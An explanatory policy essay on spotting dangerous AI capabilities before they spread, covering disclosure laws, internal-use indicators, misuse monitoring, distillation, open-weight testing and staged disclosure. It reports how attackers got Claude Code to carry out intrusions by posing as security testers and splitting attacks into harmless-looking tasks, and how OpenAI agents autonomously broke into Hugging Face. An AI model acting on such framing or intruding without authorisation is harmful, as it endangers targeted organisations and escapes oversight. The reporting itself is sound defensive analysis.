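Outside testers see only the models that a developer decides to show them. Otherwise, outsiders depend on what the company discloses, mostly on release day, when it may already have used the model for months. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government and universities. The paper found that developers often use new models for their own research before releasing them. Outsiders usually can't tell how long this internal deployment lasted.

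### A model known only from its papers

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by the same model, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

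The checked proofs are good evidence of ability because the reasoning can be verified without relying on OpenAI. But they leave out most of what a defender would want to know, including how many attempts the model made. If each attempt could yield one paper, 722 papers could reflect a success rate of 72% from 1,000 attempts or 0.7% from 100,000. The papers also don't show how long the model had existed before the September claim, or whether it could find weaknesses in encryption, as Anthropic's models had already done.

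OpenAI chose what to publish and when. To see what it would have had to disclose anyway, one has to look at the laws.

### What the rules require before release

| Rules | What they reveal about an unreleased model | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
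| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services, in confidence | Within 30 days of the end of each quarter |
| Illinois' SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Whether the developer followed its own safety framework, which covers internal use | The state's emergency agency and attorney general; the public gets a redacted summary | Once a year |
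| EU AI Act | That a model's training has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission | Within two weeks |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | The results of the company's own monitoring and of an outside check | A committee of the company's board | No fixed date |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and sets the strictest requirements for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds and manage the risks of internal use. When they deploy a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk.

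"Deploy" here means making the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Publishing a model's papers doesn't count, nor does giving outsiders access to the model mainly for evaluation. OpenAI therefore didn't have to publish a report on its mathematics model while it kept the model to itself, but would have had to if it had let even a few customers use it.

Before deployment, only the confidential summaries remain, and their contents depend on how the California Legislature defined catastrophic risk. The definition covers a model that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping human control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

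The condition about oversight leaves a large gap in the definition. It might exclude an attack on hospitals if a criminal gang closely directed the model, even if the attack killed people. The definition also excludes mathematical ability and most precursor capabilities. A developer could therefore comply fully without mentioning the abilities that would give the earliest warning.

California's duty to report incidents has a similar gap. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the theft of a model's parameters counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, even though it matters to anyone tracking diffusion as soon as it happens.

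### New York's deadlines

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act, has almost the same definitions, and therefore the same gaps. But it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and doesn't let them change the schedule for summaries unless the state office agrees. It also lets the office pass the summaries on to other government bodies. California's law expressly allows this for incident reports and employees' reports, but doesn't mention the summaries. Sharing them could matter a great deal, because a warning about cyber skills is useful only to people who can repair software, which a state emergency office can't do.

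New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's listing, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened a portal where large developers must register by that date, and that on 17 November its attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law.

Even so, the summaries will often come too late. Suppose a developer starts using a model internally on 2 January 2027, assesses it that month and releases it on 1 April. The summary isn't due until 30 April, four weeks after the release. If developers assess models at random times during a quarter and file on the last permitted day, the average assessment will be about 75 days old when the state receives it. Defenders against cyberattacks have a lead of only about four months, and delays of that length would use up much of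 it.

Fines are unlikely to make a reluctant company disclose more. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties. New York can seek up to $3 million for violations after the first. The bans on materially false statements about catastrophic risk may do more, because a company that a court found to have lied would lose more than the fine.

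### Audits, notifications and promises

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. An analysis by the California State Assembly says that an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law dropped them. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, most of the Illinois duties start in January 2028, and only the ban on false statements and a yearly statement about ownership and contacts start in 2027.

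Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains that the auditors will check whether developers comply with the law, which requires them to follow their own frameworks. An audit might therefore reveal that a company skipped the review it had promised before using a model extensively internally. Audits would be a poor way to learn of a new capability, since a model that appeared just after one audit could be a year old by the next.

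The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws with a duty triggered by training itself. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of knowing that it will, which can be well before training ends. The threshold is a tenth of the American one (Mondaq, *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*), so the Act covers more models. The notification doesn't cover what the model can do. Developers who have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice report that to the Commission's AI Office around the time the model goes on the market. In California, such reports go to the public (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

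The Act applies to models that companies offer in the EU. Toner and colleagues warn that it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally and outside the EU. OpenAI's mathematics model may well have been such a model.

Training thresholds of any size also miss specialised models that need little computing, such as AlphaFold.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 covers more of the companies' internal work than any of these laws but gives outsiders less information. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: companies monitor their models' capabilities during training as well as deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the results. The accord does not name a common auditor or a shared testing method. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign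 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it also creates no new legal requirements. If all six companies kept their promises, their boards would learn of new capabilities early, but each board could decide for itself whether to warn anyone.

### Numbers that would show a gain early

None of these rules requires developers to report the numbers that would best show how far ahead an unreleased model is. The most direct measure would be the test scores of internal models. Developers already test models during training, so they could report the best scores of their internal and public models each month. If public scores have been rising by a point a month and the internal model leads by six points, the company is about six months ahead of what outsiders can see. Developers could report these scores without revealing how they trained the models.

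Toner and colleagues focus on AI research because a model that is good at it could speed up progress in every other skill. They divide research work into ascending levels: engineering, running experiments, having ideas, and setting the direction of research. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. Full automation of AI research requires both, and there may be little data on them until shortly before it happens, so they suggest tracking how quickly models advance from one level to the next.

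The table lists some of their indicators, with a weakness of each.

| Indicator | What would suggest faster progress | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of engineering and experiments | Models complete longer and less tidy research tasks | Real research is messier than any test |
| Work that staff hand to models | Larger tasks, with less human review | Changes only after the ability exists |
| Computing use | A growing share goes to experiments that models designed | Commercially sensitive |
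| Training efficiency | The same training loss takes less computing | Doesn't show whether people or models made the improvement |
| Gap between internal and public models | The developer keeps its best model to itself for longer | Releases also slip for other reasons |
| Hiring | Fewer junior engineers, more research scientists | Companies change it slowly |

Training efficiency is easy to track. Suppose a developer can now reach last year's loss with a quarter of the compute, so the requirement has halved twice in a year. If the next two halvings take only six months, its methods are improving twice as fast. That would be an early sign that the time horizons in public tests may soon double faster too.

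The gap between internal and public models also affects published estimates of the diffusion lag, because those estimates count from a model's release. If developers held back their best models for longer, open-weight models could appear to keep pace with the frontier while falling further behind the leaders' internal models.

### Anthropic's index

Anthropic is one of the few companies to publish an indicator of this kind. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

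A simple calculation gives a sense of what 26% could mean. If the share *s* that models lead took no human time at all, and the rest of the work stayed the same, researchers could get through it faster by a factor of

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{1-s}$$

At 26% the factor is 1.35. If all of that turned into faster progress, a time horizon that doubles every four months would double every three months instead. The factor is 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%, so most of the acceleration would come late. The true effect could be smaller, because supervision takes time and experiments have to wait for computing power. It could also be larger, because Claude presumably helps with much of the other 74% too.

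Anthropic acknowledges that the index has a weakness because the company's own models made the ratings. They might give Claude too much credit, but a constant bias of this sort can't explain the rise. If the rater had wrongly credited Claude with even a tenth of the work that people led, the February figure could not have been below 1%. So the increase is probably real, provided that Anthropic rated both months in the same way.

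It is much harder to say where the index will go next. It would reach 51% in February 2027 if it kept gaining 25 points every six months, but at least 92% if the odds of Claude leading a piece of work kept multiplying at the same rate. Two data points are too few to tell which path it will follow, and the speed-up formula gives a factor of 2 for the first and 12 for the second.

Outsiders also can't check the ratings, and companies have reasons to shape them. Toner and colleagues note that a company may share information selectively to support a story that attracts investors. A company could report a high figure for that reason, or a low one to avoid regulation. METR's evaluators, who now work inside Anthropic, could rate a random sample of the same work by hand, and other developers could use the same definition of "leads". Until then, the index is a more trustworthy guide to the direction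 of change than to the actual level.

### Asking the people who work there

A company can leave things out of a report without writing anything false, and its own employees are the most likely to notice. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the letter criticised AI companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know about the risks.

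SB 53 protects some of these employees. A developer can't punish them for telling the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent them from doing so. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

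But the California Legislature limited this protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher watching a training run may be the first person to notice that a model has become much better at breaking into networks, but might not qualify. Other employees can rely on California's general protection for people who report violations of the law. That protection is little help if the company has broken no law, and companies can often legally keep quiet about a new capability.

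Whistleblowers have less protection in New York and Illinois. Mondaq lists whistleblower protections among the duties in all three states, but none of the ten section headings in New York's act mentions employees, and the Illinois protections start in 2028.

Whistleblowing also depends on somebody deciding to take a risk, whereas answering a question that everyone gets is easier. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, suggest that governments interview or survey technical staff and continuously test the models that companies use internally. They consider most of a company's research and engineering automated once losing its AI agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. This definition would work well in a survey because researchers could apply it from their own experience, without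 revealing how any model works.

Such a survey needn't be large. If one technical employee in ten knew of an undisclosed model and would mention it when asked, interviews with 20 people chosen at random would have an 88% chance of revealing it. Getting candid answers would be harder, since the company would probably know whom the government had interviewed. Asking everyone the same questions and publishing no individual answers would make it more difficult to trace a disclosure to one person. The dismissals at OpenAI in October show why employees might want that protection.

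### Objections to disclosure

Developers object that disclosure would expose trade secrets, and for some indicators they are right. A competitor could benefit a lot from knowing how a company uses models in its own research or divides its computing between kinds of experiment. Test scores need much less protection than training methods. Toner and colleagues suggest giving detailed figures to the government and general ones to the public. Both state laws already keep internal-use summaries out of public records and let companies redact trade secrets from the documents they publish.

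Publicly announcing a new capability can help rivals catch up by showing them what is possible, but defenders can still benefit. If an announcement shortens the diffusion lag by one month and lets defenders start three months earlier, they gain two months. A confidential notice would avoid most of the risk of alerting rivals, but an office that kept a list of every company's most dangerous unreleased models would be an attractive target for spies. The notice should therefore state the skill and the level reached but omit the method. Developers accept the risk of alerting rivals when publicity suits them, as OpenAI did with its 722 manuscripts.

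Some of the former officials at CSET's workshop had found companies willing to share information informally, and said strict legal duties might lead the companies' lawyers to restrict that sharing. A rule could also keep requiring today's indicators after better ones appear. Both are reasons to keep any legal duty short, but they are weaker reasons for having none, because a company can stop sharing informally at any time. Anthropic did so when it withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release.

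It is also unclear whether anyone will read the reports or be able to judge them. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that the Illinois audits would require highly subjective judgements, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). A quarterly summary in a company's own words could require them too, and an official with no background in cryptography or network security may not be able to interpret it. New York has gone furthest in addressing this. It has set up a centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review the companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

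A shorter report would also be easier to read. Developers could agree in advance on a few tests and a score for each, and notify a government testing institute within 72 hours when any internal model reached one of those scores. New York already sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The institute would learn in January about the model that a developer starts using on 2 January and releases on 1 April, and it could ask to test the model while the developer was still the only company that had it.

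## Watching for new capabilities in use

When people start using a model, they can reveal abilities that nobody tested for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that, in April 2026, was using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps. Within two weeks, these personas chatted with at least 25,000 users, although the studio advertised its service as fully human. Tests of cyber or biological skills would not have revealed this ability, and OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability a year earlier.

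Evidence from use usually comes later than test results. Somebody has to get access to the model, find a use for the new ability and do something noticeable with it. Then somebody else has to notice, investigate and tell the public. The delays below come from recent cases.

| Source | Delay before the public knew | Likely false alarm | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' monitoring of accounts | About two months | Security staff doing legitimate tests | Other companies' models and privately run ones |
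| Counts of software flaws | Five weeks | More searching, with no better model | Flaws that attackers find and keep |
| Victims' reports | Five days, and ten to identify the model | People using ordinary automated tools | Attacks that nobody notices |
| Signs of distillation | Roughly one to four months | Large customers with repetitive work | Whether the copy learned the skill |
| Tests of new open-weight models | One week | Memorised answers | Models that nobody publishes |

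### Suspicious accounts

Developers can examine how customers use the models they host. Automatic classifiers flag suspicious requests, and investigators then look into the accounts behind them.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. The operators had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They had also split the attacks into small tasks that each looked legitimate, but Anthropic eventually detected them from their sustained activity. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and warned the targets. It told the public on 13 November.

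Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and breached a handful of them. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that the group breached at least 30.

Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the hands-on work. At peak times it carried out several operations per second, which no human team could have directed one by one. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files and not just giving advice. The evidence for a Chinese group included its targets and its overlap with known Chinese infrastructure. The operators also kept office hours, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday.

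Other security experts doubted how much Claude had really done. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let others check for the same attacker. He also said defenders could already detect the techniques Anthropic described. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said it was still unclear which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools. Daniel Card, another researcher, called the announcement "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared the traces privately.

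Klein also said that people had done the hardest part, building the software that directed Claude, and had reviewed Claude's findings before it moved on. Claude sometimes claimed to have working passwords that turned out to be useless. Still, he thought the same operation would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude.

The critics were right that outsiders could not verify the 80–90% figure. Klein's estimate matters more for early warning, because a shortage of skilled people limits many attackers. That estimate is also unverified, but a defender who waited for independent proof that AI agents could carry out a real intrusion would have waited eight more months, until the attack on Hugging Face.

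In September 2026, Anthropic reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to individuals. Free software now provides much of what the 2025 group had to build. Because attackers can put a better model into a system they already have, the next delay between a new model and its misuse will probably be shorter.

False alarms are common because attackers are rare among customers. Suppose 10 accounts in a million belong to attackers, and a classifier flags nine of them and 0.1% of the other accounts. Investigators then have about 1,009 accounts to check, and more than 99% of them are innocent. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' research institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

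Outsiders also learn little from misuse reports about the newest models, where new capabilities are most likely to appear first. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but the only misuse it found of its more capable Fable and Mythos models was one case of distillation. Safeguards and restricted access may have kept attackers away from those models, or Anthropic may have failed to detect other misuse.

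### More software flaws than usual

When a model gets better at finding security flaws, companies that use it to check their own products may report more flaws. The security company Palo Alto Networks had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 7 April 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and also tried Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. On 13 May, it published 26 entries in the public catalogue of security flaws. Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) says the entries covered 75 separate issues, and that the company usually publishes fewer than five a month.

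That is more than five times the usual number of entries. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a higher multiple because it counts issues rather than entries, and one entry can cover several issues. Both increases are far too large to be luck, but they could have causes other than a better model.

The company had just completed its first full scan of more than 130 products with these models, so it was probably finding flaws that had built up over years. The count should fall once it has fixed them, even if the models keep improving. Its staff had also put a lot of work into the software that connected the models to the code. A critic at flyingpenguin argues that the company's list of advisories contradicts its account. To separate the model's contribution from the extra effort, the company could run an older model on the same code with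 the same software and budget.

Unchecked reports are even less reliable. According to DigitalToday, about 30% of the models' findings were false on average. If that rate applied here, staff had to review about 107 reports to find the 75 real issues.

AISI's testing of Mythos Preview in April had already given warning, but the May count suggested that the models' skill carried over from test networks to commercial products. Attackers do not publish the flaws they find, so counts like this mostly show what defenders can do. Palo Alto Networks estimated that attackers would broadly have the same capabilities in three to five months, between mid-August and mid-October. By mid-October, open-weight models had at most just caught up with the first of the April models, so the estimate was, if anything, a little early.

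### What victims report

The victim of an attack sees what the attacker can do against live defences, which most simulated networks lack. Hugging Face reported the July 2026 intrusion before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | The agents take their first recorded action |
| 11 | They enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
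| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing which model was behind it |
| 19 | OpenAI finds related activity in its own network and starts investigating |
| 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face and realises that both had found the same incident |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the first three dates, and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* gives those for OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI had also contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, apparently to ask whether OpenAI itself had been affected.

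Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system that sorts security alerts flagged the intrusion. The company used other AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It could tell that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not whether the agent ran on a hosted model or an open-weight one.

The incident turned out to be evidence of what a leading developer's models could do, although on 16 July a reader could reasonably have taken the report as a sign that strong cyber skills had spread beyond the leading developers. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the models as its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. Outsiders might otherwise never have learned what the prototype could do.

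Early accounts of an incident can also get important details wrong. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reported that an agent had been inside Hugging Face's system for two and a half days before it carried out more than 17,600 hacking actions. By Dubach's account, that figure is the total for the whole four-and-a-half-day campaign, including the time before the break-in. The Examiner's version suggests an intruder that hid and waited, which would be a different skill for testers to worry about.

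Victims can also mistake a person using ordinary automated tools for an AI agent. Reports of AI attacks come only from companies able to notice them. A small hospital without monitoring like Hugging Face's might see only that its computers had stopped working.

### Signs of copying

Defenders can spot signs of distillation before a capability reaches another developer, because that developer still has to train and release its model. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of similar prompts about a few valuable skills, sent by many accounts with the same timing or payment methods. It discovered MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

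A developer that checks accounts one by one would often miss such a campaign. Anthropic says Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period. That is an average of fewer than six requests per account per day, and many would have looked like normal use because they came from real customers.

Anthropic's first announcement covered 16 million exchanges by three companies. Anthropic later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. But the number of exchanges doesn't show which skills a copying company will gain. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the copied answers contain little about those subjects.

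Sometimes it is clearer which capability a developer is trying to copy. Before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, Anthropic found the company collecting answers to hacking challenges, mainly from another American developer's best model. Z.ai had first tried Claude Fable, but gave up because the safeguards got in the way. The campaign fits with GLM-5.3's large gains on tests of exploitation, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying that a rival's safeguards were weaker. If defenders had heard about the campaign in July, they could have guessed which skill would spread next, but Anthropic published the case only in September, when anyone could already download the model.

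A company with a lot of repetitive work, such as labelling documents, can produce similar traffic, so investigators need evidence of who is behind it. Just Security notes that OpenAI and Google also reported attempts to extract their models' abilities. These reports make it less likely that Anthropic misread its logs, but all three developers compete with the companies they accuse. According to an article from Fudan University, the three began sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum in the spring.

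If a company buys recorded conversations from resellers, as SenseTime did, developers can't detect this until the company uses the developers' models to process the conversations. Usage records also don't help if a rival steals a model's parameters or develops the capability independently.

### Testing every new open-weight model

The most direct way to learn that a capability has spread is to test each leading open-weight model when it comes out. AISI chooses models that could be the best open-weight ones at cyber tasks when they are released. Because CAISI had already tested DeepSeek V3.1, it could report that Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement, which a one-off test would not have shown.

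Such testing can be quick. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment a week later, on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's own deadline for publishing the parameters. TechInformed reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests. Testers of open-weight models therefore depend less than testers of closed models on a special version that does not refuse requests.

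*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the institutes did not name the American models that did much better than K3. Without names, readers can't look up release dates and work out how many months K3 was behind. When Kimi K3.1 Pro launched in October, the only cyber result came from Moonshot, and The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* noted that nobody had independently verified it. Moonshot waited more than a week to publish the parameters, which was enough time for another test as quick as K3's.

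Testers should repeat the test on the downloaded parameters, because that version may differ from the one the developer hosts. They should test again a few weeks later, once others have had time to improve the model. If a model passes on release day, no time remains to prepare before that skill spreads.

### Attackers who run their own models

When an attacker downloads a model, its developer has no account to monitor. CyberScoop reported that Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese state hackers would use Claude when they could have built something of their own. She suspected that they wanted attention. Similar groups may also have been using private models without anyone noticing.

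Reports of misuse may fall even as misuse becomes more common. Suppose attackers run 100 campaigns in a year, 60 of them on hosted models, and developers detect half of those, producing 30 reports. The next year there are 200 campaigns, but only 40 use hosted models because good open-weight models are now available. Developers still detect half of the campaigns on hosted models, so reports fall to 20 even though attacks have doubled.

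Victims can notice an attack whichever model the attacker used, including models that attackers run themselves, which developers can't monitor. If victims report more automated attacks while developers find less misuse, attackers have probably moved to such models.

### Combining weak signals

Each of these signals has too many innocent explanations to be convincing alone. Bayes' rule provides a way to combine them. For each piece of evidence *e*, a defender estimates how likely it would be if the feared claim *H* were true and how likely if it were false. The ratio of the two shows how far the evidence should change the odds:

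$$\frac{P(H\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(\text{not }H\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(e_i\mid H)}{P(e_i\mid \text{not }H)}$$

Suppose a defender initially thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that criminals can now get a model that breaks into hospital networks without human help. All the percentages in this example are invented.

| Evidence during one month | Likelihood if true | Likelihood if false | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
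|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital reports an automated break-in by an unknown model | 30% | 10% | 3 | 14% |
| A developer reports distillation aimed at cyber skills | 60% | 30% | 2 | 24% |
| Software makers report twice as many flaws as usual | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 28% |
| The best open-weight model fails all ten attempts at a simulated attack | 30% | 90% | 1/3 | 12% |

The flaw count changes the probability very little, because defenders' own use of AI would raise the count either way. The failed test changes it more but is not decisive, because ten attempts are few and criminals may have trained the model further. The final probability of 12% is still above 9%, the threshold for acting if a late response would be ten times as bad as a false alarm.

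Now suppose that the hospital's intruder turns out to be a developer's own test agent, as happened to Hugging Face. The break-in is then no longer evidence of what capabilities criminals have, so its ratio becomes 1 instead of 3 and the probability drops to 4%. Counting one event twice is a separate mistake. If the defender treated a newspaper article about the break-in as independent evidence with another ratio of 3, the probability would rise from 12% to 28% without any new information.

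A lack of reports is weak evidence. A month without a hospital report has a likelihood ratio of 70% to 90%, or about 0.78, which would lower the initial probability of 5% only to about 4%.

The result also depends heavily on the guess that 10% of ordinary break-ins look automated. If 20% do, the first ratio falls to 1.5 and the final probability to 6%, which is too low to justify acting. A defender could improve the guess by checking how many past reports of automated attacks turned out to be the work of people.

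## Acting on a finding before the capability spreads

When testers find a dangerous new ability, someone has to confirm it, judge how soon anyone could use it, choose whom to tell and decide when to publish. Anthropic faced these decisions twice in 2026, in April with a model that was unusually good at breaking into networks and in November with a mathematical attack on a kind of encryption. The attack was harmless in practice, but it caused more alarm than the model because many people believed for several days that it was much worse.

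### The order of decisions

A developer can take steps that are easy to undo before the evidence is complete. For example, it can restrict a model on the day of a surprising test result and lift the restriction a week later if the result was a mistake, but it can't retract an attack method after publishing it.

To confirm a result, a second team should reach it without copying the first team's work. Confirming a software flaw may take only hours, since the team can run the attack on an isolated copy of the program and see whether it works. Checking a mathematical result can take specialists months.

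A confirmed result may still be useless to an attacker. Testers need to estimate what a successful attack costs, what equipment it requires and which systems it affects. They should also ask how much better the method would have to get before it became a threat, because others will try to improve it.

In staged disclosure, people learn of a finding in an order that depends on what they can do about it.

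| Stage | Who learns of it | What they learn | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few independent specialists | The whole result | Find mistakes and judge how practical it is |
| 2 | Makers of the affected systems and a government agency | Which systems are affected, and how | Write and test repairs |
| 3 | Hospitals, banks and other operators | What to install or replace, and by when | Install the repairs |
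| 4 | The public | What is affected and what isn't | Update devices and ignore false rumours |
| 5 | Everyone | The method | Check it and build better defences |

Each stage adds people who might leak the news. If each person has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 19% among 21 specialists and 87% among 200 engineers and officials. A developer should therefore have a short public statement ready before it tells the first outsider.

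Publishing the method makes sense once most affected systems have been repaired, or once rivals are likely to find the method anyway. If the specialists agree that a result is harmless, nothing needs repair, and the developer can go straight from the first stage to the last.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. It gave selected companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. Palo Alto Networks, one of the participants, soon reported flaws at several times its usual rate.

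| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Palo Alto Networks gets access to Mythos Preview | 0 |
| Later in April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appears, with similar cyber skills | Under 24 |
| 13 May | Palo Alto Networks discloses 75 security issues | 36 |
| 25 August | Z.ai publishes the parameters of GLM-5.3 | 140 |
| Mid-October | Open-weight models have, at best, just caught up with Mythos Preview | About 190 |

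Anthropic's restriction therefore kept this level of skill from other leading developers' customers for less than a month. But OpenAI could monitor GPT-5.5 users and ban those who misused it, which no developer can do with an open-weight model. Defenders' head start over open-weight models was more important, and it lasted at least four and a half months.

It is harder to say how well they used it. A count of disclosed flaws doesn't show how many customers installed the repairs. A repair also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. In October, GLM-5.3 was already turning Firefox repairs into working attacks in this way. So users have to install each repair before somebody works out the attack.

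Hurrying also carries risks. ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) links to a report that US officials blamed recent technology outages on the push to fix vulnerabilities. A hospital that installs an untested update overnight may lose its network even if nobody attacks it.

Restricted access also leaves out some defenders. A small maker of hospital equipment gains little from the programme unless it is a member or uses software that a member has repaired. Even government agencies can lose access. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, could no longer use Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

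Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, expects models like Mythos to eventually find all the old flaws in software, but only after "two years of pretty scary disclosures" (Nolan, 2026, *'This isn't over'*). Open-weight models trail the leading models in cyber skills by four to seven months. If Prince is right, restricting one model won't give defenders enough time to fix every flaw, so they should start with the systems whose failure would do the most harm.

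### The rumour about RSA

In the second case, an unreleased Claude model found a way to attack lattice-based cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Quantum computers can solve some problems much faster than ordinary computers, but none is yet large enough to break the encryption in use today. Anthropic shared the results with outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them.

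Word of the finding got out early, reaching researchers after a workshop at MIT in mid-November, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Omni's *Så orsakade Claude kaos och panik i krypteringsvärlden* reports that a draft appeared late one evening in a chat channel for encryption experts.

People who had not seen the draft guessed that it concerned RSA, which protects much online banking and many websites. RSA is secure because nobody knows a fast way to find two large prime numbers from their product. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) trace how the rumour grew.

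| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he has heard many rumours of a fast method for finding the primes, but doesn't know how far to believe them; he later strikes the comment out |
| 27 November | Aaronson writes that a coming breakthrough will not endanger systems in use |
| 28 November | An app developer posts that an AI company has broken 2,048-bit RSA, and Elon Musk replies that he has heard this too |
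| 29 November | An Anthropic engineer links to the website of a new group of cryptographers, then says that this is not an announcement |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes four papers, none of them about RSA |

The new group, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, consisted of 21 cryptographers who had organised to help the world respond to possible breaks. Several of them had seen Anthropic's results in advance. Setting up the group was sensible, but doing it in public during the rumours made an emergency seem more likely. The next developer with such a result can use the existing group.

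### Why the published attack is harmless

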